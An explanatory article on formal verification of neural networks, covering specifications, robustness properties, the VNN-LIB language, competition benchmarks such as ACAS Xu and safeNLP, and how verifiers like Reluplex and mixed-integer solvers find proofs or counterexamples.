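# Formal verification of neural networks against logical specifications, and the case for a topological semantics

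## What does it mean to prove that a neural network meets a specification?

Formal verification of neural networks tries to prove mathematically that a trained network satisfies a stated requirement on every input in a given set. It borrows most of its ideas from the verification of ordinary software. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces that older work to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and combined those facts, and proofs about networks still work in much the same way. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of a network that steers an aircraft clear of other aircraft. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared the programs that carry out such proofs. A smaller group of researchers has proposed using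 topology, the part of mathematics that deals with nearness and continuity, to describe what a network computes, and some of them hope this will help with verification.

### The network as a function

For the purposes of a proof, a trained network is a fixed function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label, with the highest-scoring label chosen. The network alternates between weighted sums and activation functions. In a weighted sum, it multiplies each incoming number by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more constant. It then applies an activation function to the sum, very often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training chooses the weights, and verification usually begins after training, when the weights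 are fixed. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the network as a pure function, meaning that the same input always gives the same output and running the network has no other effect.

Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes a single number x. One unit multiplies x by 1 and applies ReLU, another multiplies x by −1 and applies ReLU, and the output unit adds the two results:

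f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 0.5 the units produce 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. For x = −0.8 they produce 0 and 0.8, and the output is 0.8. At least one of the two terms is always zero, and their sum, f(x), is the absolute value of x. The graph of f bends at zero, where one ReLU switches off and another switches on. Large networks have a great many of these bends, which make them hard to analyse.

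### Specifications and counterexamples

Turing's proof covered everything the factorial program was meant to do. Albarghouthi points out that no comparable proof is possible for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network in the first place. People can still write down narrower requirements.

A specification has two parts. The precondition picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition picks out the acceptable outputs. The network meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. For the small network above, take the specification "for every x from −1 to 1, f(x) is below 1.5". In a notation that verification inherited from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who introduced it for ordinary programs in 1969, it looks like this:

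{ −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 }  r ← f(x)  { r < 1.5 }

Computer scientists call such an expression a Hoare triple: a condition before, a piece of program, a condition after.

The most studied requirement is local robustness, which means that the network's decision should stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states it formally: if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, where c is the given input and ε the permitted distance, then x and c have the same highest-scoring label. In Albarghouthi's example, the input is an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the network should still read the same digit when every pixel's brightness may change by up to 0.1.

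A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. The running specification has none. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.5, x = 0.95 would be a counterexample, and that alone would disprove the specification. Proving a specification therefore means proving that no counterexample exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition's files describe the counterexamples to look for. The file for the running example would describe an x between −1 and 1 with f(x) at or above 1.5. A competing tool would have to find such an x or show that there is none.

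### Why tests do not add up to a proof

The running specification is true, and the proof has two cases. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every x from −1 to 1, so the maximum of f on the interval is 1, reached at both ends, and 1 is below 1.5. The proof covers infinitely many inputs in two lines of algebra because each line uses only the sign of x and the bounds on it.

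Now suppose that someone tests f on a million numbers between −1 and 1 instead. Every test passes. The results still prove nothing about the numbers in between, and one can show this by building another network that passes the same million tests and breaks the specification. Pick two numbers a and b in the interval, a below b, with no tested number strictly between them. Let m be the midpoint and w the distance from a to m, and add to f the term

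(2/w) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)]

This term is zero up to a, rises to 2 at m, returns to zero at b and stays there. The new network is also built from weighted sums and ReLUs, and it gives the same output as the old one on every tested number, but at m its output is at least 2. Someone with only the test results cannot tell which network produced them. More tests make the gap narrower and the spike steeper, but some gap always remains.

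Tests can prove more when we already know something about the function. The output of f never changes by more than its input does. Given that fact, five tests at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 would be enough, because every x in the interval is within 0.25 of a tested number and the outputs at the tested numbers are at most 1, so f(x) cannot exceed 1.25. But the fact about the rate of change comes from reading the weights. It is itself a proved statement about infinitely many inputs, and the argument depends on it for every input that was not tested.

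A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so in principle it could test a network on every possible input. This is practical for a network with one input, because only about two billion numbers in the common 32-bit format lie between −1 and 1. The handwritten digit has far too many variations to test. If each pixel has 256 grey levels, a change of up to 0.1 leaves it at least 26 possible values, and 784 such pixels make more than 10^1100 images.

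Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Singh and colleagues note that testing on a finite set of inputs is nonetheless standard practice for neural networks, and that the untested inputs may include some that occur often once the network is in use.

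### What a verifier promises

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and looks for a proof or a counterexample. It may also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse for the case. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every specification it declares proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true specification in the class it handles. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" never misses a true specification.

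The running example gives a less trivial case of incompleteness. Suppose a verifier records only that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. This omits the fact that the two are never both positive. The verifier can then conclude only that their sum, f(x), is at most 2. That bound is correct but does not rule out 1.5, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the specification is true.

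Many verifiers accept this kind of incompleteness in exchange for speed. Singh and colleagues explain that no program can settle every question about every program, and that the same holds for networks in general. A complete method does exist for checking the robustness of ordinary ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the network. The two-case proof suggests why. Each ReLU is either on or off, so two of them allow four combinations (the proof needed only two), and fifty allow more than a thousand trillion.

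Soundness is proved for a method, but the program that implements the method may still have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested well-known verifiers for such bugs. The researchers trained 26 networks to contain 206 planted counterexamples, hidden well enough that the usual quick searches for bad inputs would miss them, and then ran the verifiers on them. A verdict of "proved" on such a case is an error. They found bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN later won VNN-COMP 2026, so these bugs are not limited to obscure software.

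The competition has the same problem, because its organisers do not generally know the right answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10. This rule makes sense because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas checking a proof may take a lot of work. However, a tool that wrongly reports "proved" is not penalised if no other tool finds a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old worry that automated proof only moves the question of correctness from the program to the prover. It gives a 2007 reply by Arkoudas and Bringsjord, who propose having a separate checker go over the finished proof. The checker is easier to verify than the prover because it can be a small program.

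### From symbols to the machine

The two-case proof replaced ReLU(x) with x on paper to establish what a computer will output, without running any code. Justifying this step requires a semantics, a mathematical account of what a program means. *The Formal Semantics of Programming Languages* (Winskel, 1993) describes three styles of semantics, and the small network can illustrate all of them.

Operational semantics describes the steps a machine takes. Given x = −0.8, the machine running f multiplies x by 1 to get −0.8, replaces that with 0, multiplies x by −1 to get 0.8, keeps that, and adds the two results to get 0.8. Denotational semantics describes the function that the program computes, here the absolute value. A program that checks the sign of x and flips it if it is negative takes different steps but has the same denotation. Winskel's remaining style, axiomatic semantics, gives rules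 for proving what is true of a program. Hornischer, in *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, calls the corresponding description logical. A logical description gives the meaning of a program through its properties. The running specification is one such property of f, and "the output is never negative" is another.

These descriptions are useful together only if they agree, which has to be proved. One theorem connects the proof rules with the function by showing that any Hoare triple derivable from the rules is true of the function the program computes. The lecture slides for RWTH Aachen's *Semantics and Verification of Software* prove this for a simple programming language by checking that each rule preserves truth. A second theorem must connect the function with the machine's steps by showing that a machine started on x stops with exactly the value the function assigns to x. Together,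 the two theorems ensure that a Hoare triple derived from the rules holds for every run of the program. Hornischer lists a further kind of agreement, Stone duality, in which a program's properties jointly determine its denotation and the denotation determines the properties. For f, this means roughly that f is completely determined by whether it maps each interval of inputs into each interval of outputs.

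In neural network verification, the weak link is between the function and the steps that compute it. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to the boundary of a specification, whether something counts as a counterexample can depend on numerical details of the run. The two-case proof for the small network also holds for the computer's arithmetic, because multiplying by 1 or −1, cutting off at zero and adding zero involve no rounding. Running a network with ordinary weights does involve rounding, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the computer's arithmetic.

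The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988, in a debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that a proof can establish that a program is correct relative to its specification, but not that the physical computer will run it correctly, because the computer may malfunction. This seems right, and no choice of semantics removes the limit. It is a reason to keep testing deployed systems, but it doesn't make the proof less valuable for the program.

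### Open, closed, compact, continuous

Topological semantics describes what a network computes as a continuous map, and uses open sets to represent properties that finite observation can confirm. "Topological" here does not refer to a network's wiring diagram, which engineers sometimes call its topology, or to the measured shape of a data set (its clusters, loops and holes).

A set of numbers on the number line is open if every number in it has some room on both sides that also belongs to the set. The numbers below 1.5 form an open set. Even 1.49 has room, because every number within 0.005 of it is still below 1.5. A set is closed if the numbers outside it form an open set, so the numbers from 1.5 upwards, including 1.5, form a closed set. Despite the everyday meaning of the words, a set can be neither open nor closed, as with the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1.

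On the number line, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the set of numbers from −1 to 1, ends included. In general, a set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already cover it. This is useful because it lets us go from infinitely many points to finitely many pieces. The set of numbers strictly between −1 and 1 is not compact. The open intervals from −0.9 to 0.9, from −0.99 to 0.99, from −0.999 to 0.999 and so on together cover it, but no finite selection of them does.

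A function is continuous if one can keep its output as close as one likes to f(x) by keeping the input close enough to x. The small network is continuous, since inputs 0.01 apart give outputs at most 0.01 apart. So is every network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, because each step is continuous and a chain of continuous steps is continuous. Topologists prefer an equivalent definition, in which a function is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs it sends into that set form an open set. In the running example, the outputs below 1.5 come from the inputs strictly between −1.5 and 1.5. The network meets the specification exactly when the compact set of numbers from −1 to 1 lies inside that open set, which it does with 0.5 to spare at either end.

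## How is a specification written, and which requirements resist being written?

The specification of the small network fits on one line because its input and output are numbers with no further meaning. A specification for a real network has the same two parts, but somebody has to decide which inputs matter and which outputs are acceptable, and express both decisions as inequalities. Engineers can do this for an aircraft controller using the physical units of its inputs, but often nobody knows how to do it for a network that processes photographs or sentences.

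### Four common kinds of requirement

Local robustness is the easiest to write. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give a version that also covers networks whose output is a quantity rather than a label:

for every x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the given input, ε is the largest permitted change to it, and δ is the largest tolerable change in the output. In one case that Ladner and colleagues describe from VNN-COMP 2026, the network sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, and each colour value may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-value scale. One can write this requirement without knowing what a photograph shows, so it suits any classifier. It is also weak on its own, because a network that gives every photograph the same label is perfectly robust.

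ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, allows more specific rules. Each of its networks takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score wins. One rule, known as Property 3, covers another aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". If y₁ is the score for that advisory, the rule reads:

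l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁, …, l₅ ≤ x₅ ≤ u₅ implies y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

The bounds l and u turn phrases like "directly ahead" into intervals of angles, distances and speeds. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could choose these bounds because every input is a physical measurement. The competition uses ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

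Monotonicity means that a larger input must not lead to a smaller output:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Some databases use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return. Loosening a query's conditions cannot reduce the true number of rows, so it should not reduce the estimate either. This requirement compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write fairness in a similar way, requiring equal outputs for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. Collins Aerospace proposed a more local comparison for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. One input is fixed at a recorded value, and only the other varies, by shifts of 5% to 20% from it.

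Stability concerns a controller that acts again and again, for instance one that keeps a drone hovering. Engineers look for a function V, called a Lyapunov function, that behaves somewhat like energy: it is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the system settles towards the target. With F(x) for the state one step after x, the central condition is:

c₁ < V(x) < c₂ implies V(F(x)) < V(x)

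In the competition's version, the controller flies a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions, and each specification covers a ring of states between two values of V. The step F depends on the drone's physics as well as on the controller. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, which proposed the benchmark, trained a small ReLU network to approximate the physics so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the approximate drone, and whether it also holds for a real one depends on the approximation error, which the proof does not account for.

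### The file describes the counterexample

Most verifiers read specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. The network comes in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which many machine-learning tools can export. For the small network and the specification "for every x from −1 to 1, f(x) is below 1.5", the main lines of a VNN-LIB file would be:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
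(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

X0 is the input, Y0 is the output, and the comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. The three lines together describe a counterexample, so the last line requires the output to be at least 1.5, although the output is supposed to stay below 1.5. The verifier returns "satisfiable" if it finds a counterexample, which shows that the specification is false, and "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exists, which proves the specification.

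Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the specification file has to negate the requirement by hand. This step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a network should keep reading a digit as 7. The requirement is that the score for 7 beats all nine other scores, so its negation is that at least one other score equals or exceeds the score for 7, which has to be written with "or". Someone who writes "and" instead describes an input on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 7. There may be no such input even when the network often confuses 7 with 1. The verifier would then correctly return "unsatisfiable", and the writer would mistake this for a proof of robustness.

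### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of the language. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different files. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, although the input and output could each contain many numbers. It provided no way to state whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded ones that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool had interpreted a file correctly.

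People worked around the limits by changing the network. To check monotonicity, they merged two copies of a network into one larger network. In a benchmark about steering aircraft on the ground, the permitted output depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input into the output, where the specification file could refer to both. In a power grid benchmark, the physical constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacked, so the proposers built the constraints into the network itself. Roy and colleagues object that after such changes the verifier no longer checks the network that people run. It also cannot easily reuse its analysis of one merged copy for the other.

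Version 2.0 lets a file declare several networks and state how they are related. Here is a description of a counterexample to monotonicity for a network with one input and one output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
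```

The line with "equal-to" means that both declarations refer to the same network. This file is satisfiable for the network f(x) = |x|, because the output falls from 1 to 0 as the input rises from A = −1 to C = 0. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A file can also refer to values inside a network, which version 1.0 did not allow.

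The word "real" in the example is a type. It lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact numbers, so the result may not hold when a computer runs the network. Writing "float32" instead asks for a result about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Declaring the type doesn't make the mathematics of rounding easier, but readers of the file will agree on what it claims.

Accounts differ on whether nonlinear operations are new in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues list them among the additions. Roy and colleagues write in one place that the arithmetic operations are unchanged and in another that nonlinear arithmetic is new. The accounts probably differ because version 1.0 had a multiplication sign but no agreed rules for it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the old language as part of linear arithmetic, which allows multiplying a variable by a constant but not by another variable. The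 2.0 grammar allows the product of two variables. It has no sines or cosines, so the designers of the power-grid benchmark would still need their workaround.

Roy and colleagues also wrote out the grammar, typing rules and semantics in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs. The remaining weak point is that ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, an operation most image networks use, in one sentence with no formula. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore lists what any network format must supply, including the function each network computes, and defines everything else in terms of that list. A VNN-LIB file then has an exact meaning if the network file does. A working group has been preparing a precise account of part of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

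Adoption was quick. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version, and four in the secondary track had only a 2.0 version.

### Stop signs

A better language helps people who already know which inequalities they want, but for some requirements nobody does. Xie and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Stating this as a condition on pixels would mean describing every arrangement of brightness and colour that shows a stop sign, at any distance, angle and position, and in any light. They note that Seshia and Sadigh suggested in 2016 that this may be impossible. People train a network to recognise stop signs because nobody has such a description.

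Xie and colleagues propose to train a second network, g, whose only job is to detect stop signs, and to use it in the specification. If f is the network that drives the car, the requirement becomes:

{ x₁ = x₂ }  y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂)  { if y₂ = yes then y₁ = decelerate }

Both networks receive the same image, and f must brake whenever g detects a sign. Existing verification methods apply because g, like f, consists of weighted sums and activation functions. Xie and colleagues built a prototype by extending the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once.

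Xie and colleagues tested their prototype on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 2,200 verification tasks in all. One of the properties was a simplified form of the stop-sign rule: if a detector for class c recognises the image, the main classifier must output c. On traffic signs, the prototype proved this for every network. On digits, it found a counterexample in every task except one, which ran out of time. The networks were very small, and the traffic-sign classifiers in this test had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and took images of 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues suspect that the property held on traffic signs because of the low resolution. They had not trained any of the networks to satisfy it. The experiment shows that the method runs, but gives little indication of what would happen with a network that could drive a car.

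Another problem would remain even with larger networks. The proof establishes only that f brakes whenever g detects a sign. If g misses a sign half hidden by a branch, the specification does not require f to brake. If g mistakes a red awning for a sign, the verifier reports a counterexample even though f was right to drive on. If g never detected a sign, every possible f would satisfy the specification. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. That is sensible, but the proof is still only as good as g's ability to recognise signs, which can only be established by testing. The method therefore moves the testing to a smaller network with a simpler job. This may well be worth doing, particularly if a regulator or a testing body supplies one detector for many manufacturers,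 as Xie and colleagues suggest.

The same device helps with a related problem. A specification that covers all possible images includes images of pure noise, which no camera will take. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people would rather restrict it to inputs the network will receive in use, but in most cases have no mathematical definition of those inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they required good behaviour only on images with a small rebuilding error. Without this condition, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The examples they show after adding the condition look much more like handwriting. More realistic counterexamples are useful for repairing a network, though the evidence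 for this improvement consists of a few selected pictures.

### Patterns inside the network

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, raise a different problem with local robustness. They took a test image of the digit 1 and found the most similar image in the training set. The two images differed by up to 0.53 in a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of only 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network classify the training image as an 8. So any robustness specification that holds around the training image must stop short of the test image. If this is typical, proving robustness around every training image would still cover hardly any new handwriting.

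They propose to describe the inputs by what happens inside the network. Each ReLU is active if it passes on a positive number and inactive otherwise. A neuron activation pattern is a pair of sets, A and D: the neurons in A must be active, those in D must be inactive, and the rest are free. To find a pattern for the digit 7, one runs the training images of 7 through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. A neuron goes into A if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and into D if it is active for at most 1 − δ of them. The specification is then:

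for every x that follows the pattern of 7, the score for 7 is the highest

Lowering δ excludes images of other digits but also misses more images of the right one. With δ = 1, 967 of the 980 test images of the digit 0 follow the pattern for 0, but so do 20 images of other digits. With δ = 0.99, 775 zeros and one other image follow it. With δ = 0.9, only 111 zeros do. Geng and colleagues report that a verified pattern can cover up to 84% of test images, while neighbourhoods of training images cover none. Based on their table, the 84% appears to be for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, where 959 of 1,135 images follow the pattern. Coverage across all ten digits at the same δ is about 78%.

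This is far more than local robustness can offer, but the pattern comes from the network under examination, so the specification checks only the network's consistency. It requires the network to answer 7 whenever its inner neurons behave as they usually do for a 7. If the network has learned something false about sevens, the pattern will contain the same error. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 although its label is 7. They treat it as a sign that data can be imperfect too, and the label may be doubtful, but the proof cannot settle whether the label or the network is right. Patterns seem more useful as a check while the network is running. If an input follows a verified pattern, its classification provably agrees with the pattern, and if it follows none, the system can ask a person.

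### From metres to network inputs

Sometimes people can write down a requirement precisely, but in terms that the network doesn't use. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this the embedding gap. For example, engineers think in metres and seconds, but a network usually takes numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1. A proof about the whole system has to connect the two.

Their example is a car on a straight road six units wide, in a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and the previous reading of a position sensor and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The proof has three parts. The first shows, in Agda, that the car stays on the road with any controller that obeys a certain rule. If p is the current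 reading, q the previous one and v the controller's output, the rule is:

−3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25 implies −1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25

The second part translates this rule into the network's own numbers, and the third shows that the trained network obeys the translated rule.

The translation is simple enough to follow. Positions from −4 to 4 become inputs from 0 to 1, so p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. The limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The expression v + 2p − q becomes y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, where y₀ is the network's output. A counterexample must make this at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, which gives two separate searches:

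y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75, or y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

Both must be unsatisfiable. A reader could not tell from the number 2.75 that it relates to the edge of a road, and translating by hand would be infeasible with thousands of inputs.

Vehicle is a language in which the engineer writes the rule once, in metres, together with the rescaling. From this text, its compiler produces the searches that Marabou runs, a version for Agda so that the result can be used in the proof about the car, and a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss function matters because networks often fail to learn such a rule from examples alone. Cordeiro and colleagues also report that people have found mismatches between the property used in training and the property verified afterwards, even for plain robustness. Producing both from the same text makes such mismatches less likely.

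Vehicle is a convincing answer to the problem of translation, but it cannot help with stop signs, because the engineer has no rule to translate. Cordeiro and colleagues add that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a rival platform that can also use several verifiers together.

### A box around a sentence

Language poses the same problem as the stop sign, because no formula picks out every sentence that asks whether the user is talking to a machine. The safeNLP benchmark, part of the competition since 2024, shows what can be verified without one. One of its two networks recognises such questions, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose what they are. The other deals with medical queries, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

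The designers start with a sentence from the data set and produce variants that should keep its meaning. They alter characters and words, and they have a language model rephrase the sentence. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, turns each variant into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list in the benchmark has 30 numbers, so it is a point in 30-dimensional space. The designers then find the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence, and the verifier has to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The competition used 1,080 of these problems.

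Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but one could simply run the network on the finitely many variants that define the box, so the proof adds something only for sentences that nobody thought of and that happen to land in the box. Some rephrasings of "Are you a robot?" will land outside it, and the proof doesn't cover them. Some sentences with a different meaning, perhaps "Are you a robotics student?", might land inside, and then the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify them. Many points in the box probably correspond to no sentence at all. How often each of these happens depends on Sentence-BERT, which the verifier never examines. It analyses only the small classifier that comes afterwards, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The proof is much more useful if a large share of new paraphrases fall inside the right box, which one could estimate by collecting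 some from people and counting.

### Can broad safety requirements be formalised?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim to provide formal safety guarantees for AI systems using three components. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or, more modestly, an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

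The example of the car in the crosswind has all three components on a small scale. Its world model is the road and the limits on wind and sensor error, its specification is that the car stays on the road, and its verifier is Agda and Marabou used together. The dispute is about whether anyone can do the same for a requirement like "the system does not cause serious harm".

There are good reasons for doubt. Harm is harder to define than a stop sign, and if people use a trained network to recognise it, the guarantee is only as good as the network's recognition, as with Xie and colleagues' detector. The world model is also a problem, because Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. For a system that talks to millions of people, these would include what those people go on to do. James Fetzer's old objection, that a proof about a program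 cannot rule out a fault in the machine, applies here to everything the system affects.

The proposal contains partial answers. The world model need not be complete, and its level of detail can depend on the specification and on where the system will operate. Modelers who are unsure can include more possible futures than will really occur. They can also use several models or several specifications, with a probability for each. But if the model of the car allows the wind to shift without limit, no controller can satisfy the specification. And if the modelers use probabilities, the guarantee depends on numbers that somebody had to choose.

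The proposal seems most plausible for systems that act on the world through a few measurable quantities, such as a controller for a drone or a power grid. Engineers already write world models for such systems and can check them against measurements. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, and none of the requirements in the 2026 competition comes close to a general ban on harm. The disagreement would be easier to settle if somebody wrote a world model for an assistant in actual use and recorded how often events fell outside it.

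## How does a verifier find a proof or a counterexample?

Once a specification is written as inequalities, the verifier must find an input that violates it or prove that none exists. For example, if the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must stay below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1, a counterexample is an x in that range with f(x) ≥ 1.5. Many verifiers look for a counterexample first because that search takes little compute.

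### Searching for a counterexample

A common method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a permitted input, computes which direction brings the output closer to a violation, takes a small step that way and repeats. If a step leaves the permitted set, the method moves the input back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the search started at x = 0.3 with steps of 0.25. The output rises with x there, so the search moves to 0.55, then to 0.8, then to 1.05, which it moves back to 1. Since f(1) = 1 exceeds 0.9, the search has found a counterexample.

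With the limit at 1.5, the same search stops at an input of 1 or −1, where the output is 1, and gives no information about the other inputs. It would probably also miss the narrow spike that a million tests missed, because the spike doesn't affect the output at inputs outside it. To prove the specification, the verifier needs a method that covers every input.

### Two cases for every ReLU

Albarghouthi divides verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods describe the network exactly and solve the resulting constraints. Abstraction-based methods run the network on a whole set of inputs at once but lose some detail.

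For an exact description of the small network, write p for the output of ReLU(x) and q for the output of ReLU(−x). Then:

either x ≥ 0 and p = x, or x ≤ 0 and p = 0

either x ≤ 0 and q = −x, or x ≥ 0 and q = 0

A counterexample also needs −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and p + q ≥ 1.5. Once the verifier has picked one case for each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain. Linear programming can decide whether these have a solution in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here there are four combinations to try:

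| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | Largest f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 |

No combination reaches 1.5, so the specification holds. For a larger network, a useful solver has to avoid trying most of the combinations.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft networks in 2017, delays the choice between a ReLU's two cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear inequalities, and at first ignores the link between a ReLU's input and output. In the running example, it might start from x = 0, p = 1 and q = 0.5. These values add up to 1.5, but p should be ReLU(0) = 0. Reluplex then adjusts the values to fix this, which may break another constraint, and it splits a ReLU into its two cases only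 if the repairs keep failing. Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times on the aircraft problems ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. Faster computers account for part of that progress, but the methods have also changed a great deal.

NeuralSAT, another entrant in the competition, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from Boolean logic solvers. When a set of choices turns out to be impossible, the solver identifies which ones caused the conflict and records a rule against repeating them together. For example, if a ReLU counts as inactive when its input is strictly below zero, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) cannot both be inactive, because x and −x cannot both be negative. In a network containing this pair, that rule would remove a quarter of all combinations of active and inactive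 ReLUs.

### A switch that is either 0 or 1

Mixed-integer programming offers another exact encoding. It allows linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers for it have existed for decades because industry uses it for scheduling and planning. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to write a ReLU this way. For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

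x = p − s, p ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, p ≤ 1 − z, s ≤ z, where z is 0 or 1

The variable z determines whether the ReLU is active. If z = 0, then s must be 0, so p = x and the ReLU is active. If z = 1, then p must be 0, so x = −s ≤ 0 and the ReLU is inactive.

A solver usually begins by letting z take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This "relaxed" problem allows every value that a real run of the network can produce, plus some that no real run produces. The constraints give p ≤ 1 − z and p − x ≤ z, and adding them gives 2p − x ≤ 1, or p ≤ (x + 1)/2. The same steps for the other ReLU give q ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two bounds add up to 1, so the relaxed problem proves that f(x) stays below 1.5, and the solver never has to set a switch. If the relaxed problem had not proved this, the solver would have fixed z at 0, then at 1, and solved each case separately.

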